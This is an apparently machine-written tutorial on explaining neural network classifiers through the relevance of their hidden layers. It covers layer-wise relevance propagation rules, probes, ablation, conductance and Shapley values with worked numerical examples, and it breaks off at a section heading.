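# Explaining classifiers through the relevance of their hidden layers

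## What relevance at a hidden layer means

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "dog" or "remote control", or a newsgroup post "medicine" or "space". Most classifiers of images and text are neural networks, which work in stages called layers. The first layer is the input, the last is the output, and those in between are hidden layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a particular neuron will detect. Hidden-layer relevance is a way of working out which neurons, or groups of neurons, led to a particular answer.

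In a convolutional network, each neuron covers only a small patch of the layer below, and many neurons apply the same weights, or filter, at different positions. The neurons that share a filter make up a channel, so a channel's activations form a map of where one pattern occurs. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied this design to text in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, training convolutional networks to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. Their most accurate network represents each word by 300 numbers and applies 800 filters to every pair of neighbouring words. It keeps each filter's highest activation anywhere in the post and combines those 800 values into 20 raw scores, called logits, one per topic. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Arras and colleagues explained the logit instead of the probability, as most work on relevance does; a class's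 probability depends on the other classes' logits as well as its own.

The usual explanation of a classifier's answer is a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed writing the score $f(x)$ for an image as a sum of one number per pixel, $f(x) \approx \sum_d R_d$. Pixel $d$ counts as evidence for the class if $R_d$ is positive and against it if $R_d$ is negative. The heatmap shows these values as colours, typically red and blue. Methods that divide an output in this way are called attribution methods. The paper's method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts from the output and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron contributed.

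### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap marks a place in the input. It does not tell the viewer which feature of that place mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap is strongest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. Whether the colour or the shape of the stripe counted, and how much the head counted next to the feathers, remains open. Heatmaps for other birds are little help, since they nearly always land on the head or upper body as well. When the authors divided the same answer among the channels of a hidden layer, the most relevant feature turned out to be a dotted texture, which they traced to the bird's torso. (The name "dots" is their own reading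 of example images.)

The same problem occurs with text. The topic classifier of Arras and colleagues gave relevance for the space topic to "weightlessness", a word that never occurred in the training posts. The word heatmap shows that the network had generalised, but not what it had generalised from.

Heatmaps also add together contributions that arose separately inside the network. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, write $R_{pk}$ for the joint contribution of pixel $p$ and hidden feature $k$. Under fairly mild assumptions, the value in the ordinary heatmap is the sum over features, $R_p = \sum_k R_{pk}$. A pixel that contributes +3 through one feature and −3 through another is therefore blank, like a pixel that had no effect. Even when the signs agree, the sum doesn't show how many features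 contributed. For one image and the logit "basketball", Chormai and colleagues split a single heatmap into four, which they interpret as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. A user might well object to a basketball detector that relies on faces, but would have trouble noticing this in the combined heatmap.

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether explanations built from relevant channels help people more than heatmaps do. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected the answer. Participants given the channel explanations recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it was real and correctly rejected it in 72.6% of the cases where it was not. The best of four heatmap methods reached 74.9% and 52.6%. The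 worst reached 53.7% and 49.7%, no better than guessing, and its users reported the highest confidence of any group. The channel explanations also included example images, so the relevance scores alone do not account for the gain. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, unlike someone inspecting an unfamiliar model.

### Shares of an output

The relevance of a hidden unit is the signed share of a chosen output that an attribution method assigns to that unit for a given input. The unit may be a neuron, a whole channel or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). Its relevance changes with the input, the class and the attribution method.

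Most methods aim for conservation, the property that the relevances in each layer add up to the output. Bach and colleagues give the example of a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. The three hidden relevances must sum to $f(x)$, and so must the three input relevances. They also point out that conservation alone does not make the relevances meaningful. Dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term would satisfy conservation, but every relevance would have the same sign as the output, so no unit could count as evidence against the answer.

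To illustrate a sensible division, suppose the last hidden layer has four units and the logit is just the weighted sum of their activations.

| Unit | Activation | Weight to the logit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | −1 | −2 |

The logit is 3. Unit A contributed most of it, and unit D lowered it. But unit C is the most active, and the logit is most sensitive to unit B, where a small increase in activation would change it most. C might also carry readable information, such as whether the picture was taken outdoors, without affecting this logit.

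We can check such numbers by ablating a unit, which usually means setting its activation to zero, and observing how the output changes. Ablating A lowers the logit from 3 to −2, a drop of 5, which equals A's contribution. The two are equal only because the logit is a plain sum. In earlier layers, where non-linear functions lie between a unit and the logit, the unit's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it.

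### Activity, decodability, sensitivity and contribution

Activation and relevance also differ in real networks. Achtibat and colleagues examined channels 7, 94, 357 and 446 in a late layer of the image classifier VGG-16. All four activate on buttons, so someone looking only at activation might merge them as duplicates. For a photograph of a remote control, channels 7 and 94, which detect round buttons, had positive relevance. Channel 357, which detects keyboard layouts, had negative relevance, and channel 446 had none. For a laptop, the signs of the first three were nearly reversed. Channel 446 is relevant mainly for a third class, typewriter keyboards.

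Decodability concerns what an outside observer could learn from the activations. The standard tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) describe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The researcher freezes the network, records the activations of one layer and trains a separate linear classifier to predict some label from them. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, probes for the correct class were wrong 99% of the time at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Later layers cannot contain more information about the class than earlier ones, because they are computed entirely from those earlier layers. The error falls because a linear classifier can extract the information more easily. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*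 (2026) notes that it may be there in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

A successful probe has the opposite weakness. It shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language models encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each one. Huang and Chang copied a patch's activations from one image into the network's run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, probes could read the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those activations did not change the count. In the middle layers, where probes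 did much worse, copying an object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images, all simple arrangements of black shapes, so the experiment shows that the mismatch can happen, but not how common it is.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what affects a model's answer. They had a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, judge statements true or false. They broke its activations down into 16,384 learned features and ranked these twice, by their weight in a probe for truth and by the sensitivity of the model's answer to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Ablating features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Equally large sets that ranked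 high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random sets 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, features on both lists still flipped more answers than probe-only features, but the difference shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the larger figures probably overstate the effect somewhat.

Sensitivity is the slope of the output with respect to a unit. It takes little compute, and people often mistake it for contribution. According to *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018), sensitivities describe how to change an input so that it belongs more or less to a class. They don't identify which parts make it belong there now. Arras and colleagues compared the two by scoring the words of 4,963 posts by LRP and by squared slope, then removing up to 50 words from each post and classifying it again. Deleting the highest-scoring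 words from correctly classified posts reduced accuracy most when LRP had chosen them. When they deleted the lowest-scoring words from misclassified posts, LRP's choices corrected the most errors, because strongly negative relevance picks out words that are evidence against the true topic, while the lowest squared slopes pick out words with hardly any effect. A squared slope is never negative, so it cannot distinguish evidence against a class from no evidence, at the input or at any hidden layer.

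The image version of this test is patch-flipping, which removes patches of the picture from most to least relevant and records how fast the class score falls. A steeper fall is evidence that the heatmap ranks the patches well.

### From by-product to object of study

Researchers wanted to score hidden units before heatmaps existed. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. They recognized that large outgoing weights are weak evidence of a unit's relevance, because their effects may cancel in the next layer. In one test, a network with two hidden units learned a rule with a single exception. The unit for the rule scored 1.49 on their approximate measure, and the unit for the exception scored 0.17. Relevance in this sense describes a unit's usefulness over the whole training set and does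 not explain any single answer.

To explain a single answer, LRP, the method of Bach and colleagues, works back from the output to the pixels and computes a relevance for every neuron on the way. For some time hardly anyone looked at the values for the hidden layers. Arras and colleagues suggested at the end of their 2016 paper that LRP could help people design more accurate and efficient classifiers, partly through "the analysis of intermediate relevance values at classifier 'hidden' layers", but they ran no experiment on it. Three years later, in *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers*, Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues credited the suggestion in a footnote and wrote that hidden layers are visited by methods of this kind "but rarely inspected". They explained that hidden activations are hard to translate back into anything a person can read, and they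 avoided this difficulty by choosing a classifier whose hidden layers keep the graph structure of the input sentence.

The 2022 studies of bird features and basketball courts made hidden relevances their main object of study. But scoring only the input layer is still typical of conventional methods, according to *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026), which argues that looking at that layer alone is insufficient.

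Acting on the 2016 suggestion takes several steps, and mistakes in the early ones carry over into the rest. The first step is to compute the relevances, which is straightforward for a weighted sum but contentious for almost everything else. The second is to choose the units, because a score for a single neuron is of little use if the feature is spread over fifty. The third is to find out what a relevant unit detects. Knowing that channel 357 is relevant explains nothing until a person has seen that it responds to keyboards. The fourth is to test the scores, since shares can add up exactly and still be wrong. The last is to use the scores to find shortcuts (features such as a watermark that predict the label in the data but have nothing to do with the class), to remove units a network can do without, or to change how people train and design the next one.

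## Computing hidden-layer relevance by propagating the output backwards

LRP divides relevance in the lower layers the same way as in a plain weighted sum, by treating every neuron as a weighted sum of its own inputs and dividing the neuron's relevance among them. Someone who wants the scores of one hidden layer can stop the propagation at that layer.

### The procedure

1. Run the network on the input and store every activation. Neuron $i$, with activation $a_i$, contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them. The total at neuron $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. The constant $b_j$ is the neuron's bias.
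2. Choose an output and give it a starting relevance, usually its own value.
3. Divide the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron into messages to the neurons below it: $$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$
4. Add up the messages that each lower neuron receives, $R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$. Then repeat steps 3 and 4 one layer further down.

The non-linear function that turns $z_j$ into an activation does not appear in step 3. Bach and colleagues point out that it affects the result only indirectly, through the relevance that neuron $j$ has already received from above. Most of the networks discussed here use the ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero. A ReLU neuron whose sum is negative contributes nothing to the next layer, so it gets no relevance.

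The output value from which propagation starts determines what the relevance scores explain. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from the logit of the predicted class, and suggest using the true class instead when the network is wrong. Starting from the difference between two logits would explain why the network scored one class higher than the other.

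Another common choice is to start from 1, as in an example from *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, part of the documentation for the LRP library Zennit. This divides every relevance by the logit, so the scores become fractions of the output. Xiong and colleagues fix the total at 1 in every layer to make scores from different layers comparable. Dividing by a negative logit reverses all the signs, so a unit with positive relevance then helped to push the logit down.

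In a convolutional layer, the relevance of a channel is the sum of its neurons' relevances over all positions. The last convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 512 channels with 14 × 14 positions each, so 100,352 neuron scores become 512 channel scores. A channel's score can be near zero if its positive relevance for the class in one corner of the image cancels its negative relevance in another.

### A network with three hidden units

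A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one logit, and no biases:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad h_2 = 2x_1 - 0.5x_2, \quad h_3 = -x_1 + x_2$$

$$f = 2h_1 - h_2 - 3h_3$$

For the input $(1, 2)$, the hidden activations are 3, 1 and 1, and the logit is $6 - 1 - 3 = 2$. The hidden relevances are the three terms of this sum: 6, −1 and −3. Step 3 then gives the messages to the inputs. For example, $x_1$ contributes one third of $h_1$, so it receives one third of $h_1$'s relevance, which is 2.

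| Hidden unit | Relevance | Message to $x_1$ | Message to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| $h_2$ | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | −3 | 3 | −6 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The scores in each layer sum to the logit. The input scores, 3 and −1, suggest only a mild conflict between the two features, but the hidden scores total 6 for the class and 4 against it. The score of $x_2$ is small because large messages cancel. This input raised $h_1$, which supports the class, but also raised $h_3$, which opposes it. It receives a further +1 for lowering $h_2$, which also opposes the class. Whenever an input lowers a neuron's activation, the message it receives from that neuron has the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance.

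Ablation agrees with the hidden scores because the logit is a plain sum of the hidden units' contributions, but it does not agree with the input scores. Removing $x_2$ lowers the logit to 0, whereas subtracting its relevance of −1 would raise the logit to 3. The relevances describe the network only as it ran on the original input, and removing $x_2$ switches $h_3$ off and doubles $h_2$.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient times activation

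In a ReLU network, the formula in step 3 gives the same result as multiplying each activation by the slope of the logit with respect to it. To see why, write a neuron's relevance as $R_j = a_j c_j$. This holds in the last hidden layer, where $c_j$ is the neuron's weight to the logit. An active ReLU neuron has $a_j = z_j$, so the denominator cancels and the message becomes $a_i w_{ij} c_j$. Summing over the active neurons above gives

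$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} c_j .$$

By the chain rule, the sum equals the slope of the logit with respect to $a_i$. The same argument applies to the layer below. In the example, the slopes at the hidden layer are 2, −1 and −3, and multiplying them by the activations 3, 1 and 1 gives 6, −1 and −3. The slopes at the input are 3 and −0.5, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and −1.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses this equivalence to explain why its LRP scores resembled those from multiplying inputs by gradients. The equivalence also gives the basic rule the same faults as gradients. In a deep network, the slope can change abruptly between nearly identical inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients. Samek, Arras and colleagues say this makes the basic rule's explanations of deep networks noisy, and they would use it only for simple functions such as the very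 top layers. The other rules try to produce steadier scores by changing how a neuron divides its relevance.

### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The fraction $z_{ij}/z_j$ has no upper limit. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9 to a neuron, their sum is 0.1 and the messages are 100 and −99 times the relevance being divided. The epsilon rule, which Bach and colleagues introduced for this case, adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

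$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the two messages shrink by half, to 50 and −49.5. A neuron whose inputs sum to 10 would lose only about 1% of its relevance. The rule shrinks a neuron's positive and negative messages by the same factor, and it mostly affects neurons whose inputs were weak or nearly cancelled out. The lost relevance isn't passed to any other neuron, so conservation no longer holds exactly, and a very large $\epsilon$ removes almost all of it.

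The gamma rule favours supporting evidence. Samek, Arras and colleagues credit it to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It multiplies every positive weight by $1 + \gamma$ before dividing the relevance:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the basic rule. As $\gamma$ grows, the negative messages shrink relative to the relevance being divided, and the heatmap becomes less noisy. *HiLRP* (2026), which uses $\gamma = 0.25$ throughout an image classifier, notes that conservation holds for every value of $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ also introduces a bias towards positive evidence, which checking the totals will not reveal.

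The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The 2015 paper has a plus sign before $\beta$ and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so $\beta = 1$ in the newer notation is $\beta = -1$ in the older. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) recommends $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ for "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but a heatmap's appearance is a weak reason to trust the relevance values behind it. With these settings, the negative contributions to a neuron always receive $-R_j$ in total, whether they were negligible or nearly outweighed the positive ones.

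Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that this rule is also called $z^+$ and Excitation Backprop.

Applied to the logit of the three-unit network, the rules give these hidden relevances:

| Rule | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 4.8 | −0.8 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
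| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 4.29 | −0.57 | −1.71 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Positive-only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The $\epsilon$ of 0.5 is far larger than usual, chosen only to make its effect visible. All five rows rank $h_1$ first, but the positive-only row gives zero relevance to $h_2$ and $h_3$, which cut the logit from 6 to 2. Someone using that row to look for evidence against the class, or to choose units to remove, would wrongly conclude that these two units have no effect.

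### Which rule goes where

In practice people use different rules in different layers. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the epsilon rule for the topmost convolutional layers of an image classifier and for the fully connected layers above them, where every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. For the lower convolutional layers they recommend the gamma or alpha-beta rule, which favors positive contributions and so spreads the relevance over groups of pixels. They recommend this because each pixel's separate positive or negative effect is hard to identify after many stacked non-linear layers.

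The first layer needs its own rule because the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume non-negative inputs, and pixel values are often negative after preprocessing. The usual choice for pixels is the $z^B$ rule, which uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values.

Zennit packages such assignments as "composites". One of them applies the gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ to convolutional layers, the epsilon rule to fully connected layers and the $z^B$ rule to the first layer. Another replaces the gamma rule with the positive-only rule. Negative relevance can still reach the lower layers, because the positive-only rule creates no new changes of sign but passes on the negative relevance it receives from above. In the three-unit network, using the basic rule for the logit and the positive-only rule below it gives hidden relevances of 6, −1 and −3 and input relevances of 1 and 1. Using the positive-only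 rule in both layers gives input relevances of 0.67 and 1.33. So $x_2$ counts against the class under the basic rule, as much as $x_1$ under the mixture, and twice as much as $x_1$ under the positive-only rule.

These recommendations come from work on heatmaps and need some adapting for hidden layers. A hidden unit's relevance depends only on the rules used above it. In VGG-16, three fully connected layers follow the last convolutional block. If they all use the epsilon rule with a tiny $\epsilon$, the channel scores at the end of that block are practically gradient times activation, whichever rules the composite uses for the convolutions below. The choice between the gamma and positive-only rules affects only the scores further down.

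For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek, Arras and colleagues suggest first trying the positive-only rule in every hidden layer, since it has no parameter to set. They report that it worked well for pruning and for a network that answers questions about images, though it tends not to be selective enough in ordinary image classification. The epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional text classifier. Another drawback of the positive-only rule for hidden-layer relevance is that it can't give any unit a negative score when it starts from a positive logit.

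### The justification by Taylor expansion

The rules look like a collection of tricks, and at first the choice among them was mostly heuristic. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, tried to derive them from a common principle. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a straight-line formula. If the reference point $\tilde{x}$ is a root, meaning that $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, then

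$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

and each term can serve as the relevance of one input. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a detector of buildings. A good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred and everything else unchanged, so that only the building's pixels differ and receive relevance.

Taylor expansion rarely works for a whole deep network. Searching for a nearby root is slow and may fail, and Samek, Arras and colleagues add that many of the available roots are unlike any real image, which makes the network behave erratically. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a constant, $R_j \approx a_j c_j$. The relevance is then a rescaled ReLU function of the layer below, which is exactly linear wherever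 the neuron is active, so a root is easy to find and the expansion has no error term. Neuron $j$ passes relevance $(a_i - \tilde{a}_i)\, w_{ij} c_j$ to neuron $i$, where $\tilde{a}$ is the reference point, and each choice of reference point gives a propagation rule.

In the three-unit network, each rule compares the actual hidden activations, $(3, 1, 1)$, with a different reference point. The logit is positive, so we can treat it like an active neuron. The basic rule uses $(0, 0, 0)$ as its reference point. The positive-only rule reduces only the supporting unit, $h_1$, until the logit reaches zero at $(2, 1, 1)$, where $4 - 1 - 3 = 0$. Only $h_1$ changes, so it receives all the relevance, which is its change of 1 times its weight of 2. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.25$ reduces all three units, but $h_1$ faster than the others, and the logit reaches zero at about $(0.86, 0.43, 0.43)$. The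 epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0.5$ stops before the logit reaches zero, at $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, where the logit is still 0.4, so its relevances sum to 0.4 less than the original logit.

Both 6 and 2 are defensible scores for $h_1$. Its share is 6 when the comparison is with a layer whose activations are all zero, and 2 when the comparison keeps the negative contributions in place. Samek, Arras and colleagues prefer reference points closer to the actual activations, arguing that a distant one brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. That favours the gamma rule over the basic rule, but it is an argument about what makes a good comparison and doesn't show that one set of scores is true.

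Montavon and colleagues also wanted relevances that are never negative. They acknowledged that this assumes a model without contradictory evidence, an assumption that the three-unit network violates. The other assumption, that $c_j$ is constant, holds exactly at the output. In lower layers, the argument for it is that $c_j$ depends only weakly on any single activation, through two nested sums. A later section discusses critics' objections to this step.

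### Biases, batch normalisation and products

The example had no biases, but most real networks do. A bias is part of $z_j$ and so takes a share of the relevance, which then never reaches the layer below. Bach and colleagues give the remaining total under the basic rule as

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6, and its inputs contribute 2 and its bias 1 to its total of 3. The inputs then receive a relevance of 4 and the bias receives 2. If the inputs instead contribute 4 and the bias −1, the inputs receive 8, which is more than the neuron's own relevance.

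One remedy is to spread the bias's share of the relevance over the inputs afterwards. Another, available in Zennit, is to set the bias to zero while computing relevance. Zeroing the bias restores the total but can change what the scores mean. If the inputs contribute −1 and a bias of 2 makes the neuron active, the basic rule gives the inputs the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance, because they lowered its activation. Without the bias, the inputs' share is −1 divided by −1, or 1, so they receive all of the neuron's relevance. Leaving the bias in and reporting how much relevance it absorbed is more informative.

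Batch normalisation raises a different problem. It is a layer that rescales each channel to make training more stable. After training its constants are fixed: it subtracts a mean $m$, multiplies by a scale $s$ and adds a shift $t$. When it follows a convolution, the two layers together compute

$$s\Big(\sum_i a_i w_i + b - m\Big) + t \;=\; \sum_i a_i (s w_i) + \big(s(b - m) + t\big),$$

which is a single convolution with weights $s w_i$ and a new bias. The two versions always produce the same output, but some LRP rules give them different relevances. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron, and batch normalisation multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 3, for a result of 1. Under the positive-only rule, a separate normalisation layer receives −2 from below and 3 from its own shift. The shift takes all the relevance and the convolution gets none. In the merged version the contributions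 are −3, 1 and a bias of 3, so the second input receives a quarter.

The standard practice is to merge the layers before running LRP. Rewriting a network into a standard form in this way is called canonisation. It makes scores comparable between networks that compute the same function, but it does not prove that the merged network's scores are right. Zennit merges the layers temporarily and warns users not to save the model while they are merged. For ResNets, which add a layer's input back to its output, Zennit also turns the addition into a separate layer so that an LRP rule can apply to it.

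Pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring positions, are simpler. When a layer keeps only the highest activation, the neuron that produced it gets all the relevance. Averaging is just a weighted sum with equal weights.

Networks that multiply activations together need more rules. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scales the signals in its memory using gates with values between 0 and 1. Samek, Arras and colleagues report that on standard LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate worked best. Splitting it equally, or in proportion to the two activations, did worse. Transformer attention layers also multiply activations and have their own rules.

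### Software and the cost of a run

In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) describe Zennit, which they wrote for PyTorch, and compare it with other tools. Zennit replaces PyTorch's gradient computation with propagation rules, so PyTorch returns relevances instead of gradients. Captum, a broader attribution library for PyTorch, has no built-in way to give each type of layer its own rule. iNNvestigate offers the common rules for TensorFlow and Keras but is hard to customise. Several older tools, including the original LRP Toolbox, are no longer maintained. These comparisons matter for reading published results because "LRP" may mean only the basic or epsilon rule, which in a ReLU network is close to gradient times activation.

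Such libraries assign rules to whole layers, so a new kind of layer needs new code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead wrote rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their program, DynamicLRP, handled 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound without model-specific code. This shows that the program can run on many architectures, but not whether its rules suit each of them.

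LRP needs one forward and one backward pass, whether it scores one unit or a whole layer. Ablating the 512 channels of a late VGG-16 layer one at a time would mean rerunning the layers above it 512 times per image. In a benchmark on VGG-16, Lee and Millan Arias measured 29 iterations per second for Zennit, with 1.4 GB of graphics memory, and 22 per second for DynamicLRP, with 2.3 GB. A plain gradient ran at 157 per second.

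## Scoring hidden units with gradients, path integrals and Shapley values

LRP needs a propagation rule for every kind of layer. Other scores need only the gradient of the output with respect to a unit, which any deep-learning library can compute, or the output with the unit switched off. Among the scores that take the output into account, gradient times activation requires the least computation. In a ReLU network, it gives the same scores as LRP's basic rule.

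Biases can make these scores hard to read as shares of the logit. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, computed them at each layer of ResNet-50 for a photograph of a gazelle. The logit was 18.3, but the scores in many layers summed to a negative number because biases in higher layers made up the difference. In a network retrained without biases, the scores in every layer summed to the new logit of 20.2. The signed heatmaps became more accurate, but the best unsigned ones did not improve. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that exact sums are not essential for interpretability.

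A more serious weakness is that gradient times activation uses the gradient only at the actual input, where it can be zero even though the unit matters.

### Redundant units and units that need each other

Suppose that two hidden units detect the same feature and the output is their sum, capped at 1:

$$y = \min(1,\; h_1 + h_2)$$

Both activations are 1, so $y = 1$. Their sum is well above the cap, so the slopes are zero, and gradient times activation gives both units a score of 0. Ablating one unit doesn't change the output either, because the other still brings the sum to 1, but ablating both reduces the output to 0. LRP's basic rule also gives both units a score of 0. A ReLU network can build the cap as $h_1 + h_2 - \max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, and the bias of −1 absorbs all the relevance.

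One remedy, used by conductance and integrated gradients, is to raise both units together from a baseline of 0 to 1, adding up the slope times each small step. The slope is 1 until the units reach 0.5 and 0 from then on, so each unit gets 0.5. Shapley values are instead computed by switching the units on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging each unit's effect on $y$. The first unit raises $y$ by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 0.5.

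The opposite case is an output that requires both units, such as $y = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. When both activations are 1, this output is also 1.

| Score of each unit | Redundant units | Both units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after ablating that unit | 0 | 1 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Conductance and Shapley values sum to the output in both cases, whereas gradient times activation sums to 0 in one and 2 in the other. However, ablating one of the units shows whether they are interchangeable or both indispensable, which cannot be determined from a score of 0.5.

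### Deriving conductance from integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is an attribution method for inputs. It compares an input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and follows the straight line between them. The score of input $i$ is its total change times its average slope along that line:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

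Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. If the input affects the output only through the units $h_j$ of one hidden layer, the chain rule splits each slope into one term per unit:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The conductance of unit $j$ keeps only that unit's term and adds it up over all inputs:

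$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Computing this directly means finding the slope of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is unnecessary. Along the line, input $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$ is simply the rate at which $h_j$ changes. Therefore

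$$\mathrm{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

This form also shows why the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Summing the integrand over the units in the layer gives $dF/d\alpha$, the rate at which the output changes with $\alpha$, and its integral is the difference between the two outputs. Conservation in LRP is similar, but its total is $F(x)$ itself. The two totals usually differ when the baseline is a black image, because its logit is rarely exactly zero. The proof of completeness also requires the whole signal to pass through the layer. If a skip connection carries part of the signal around the layer, the layer's units account for only part of the difference.

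A program approximates the integral with a sum over $n$ images between the baseline and the input. For each image, it multiplies the slope at unit $j$ by the change in $h_j$ since the previous image. The attribution library Captum offers this method as layer conductance. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (2026) uses it to compare models that process both images and text.

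The extra passes are not always worthwhile. In a ReLU network without biases, halving the input halves every activation and leaves the gradients unchanged. With an all-zero baseline, conductance then equals gradient times activation in every layer. The two differ only when the network has biases or non-linear functions other than ReLU, or when the baseline is not zero.

### Which path the hidden units take

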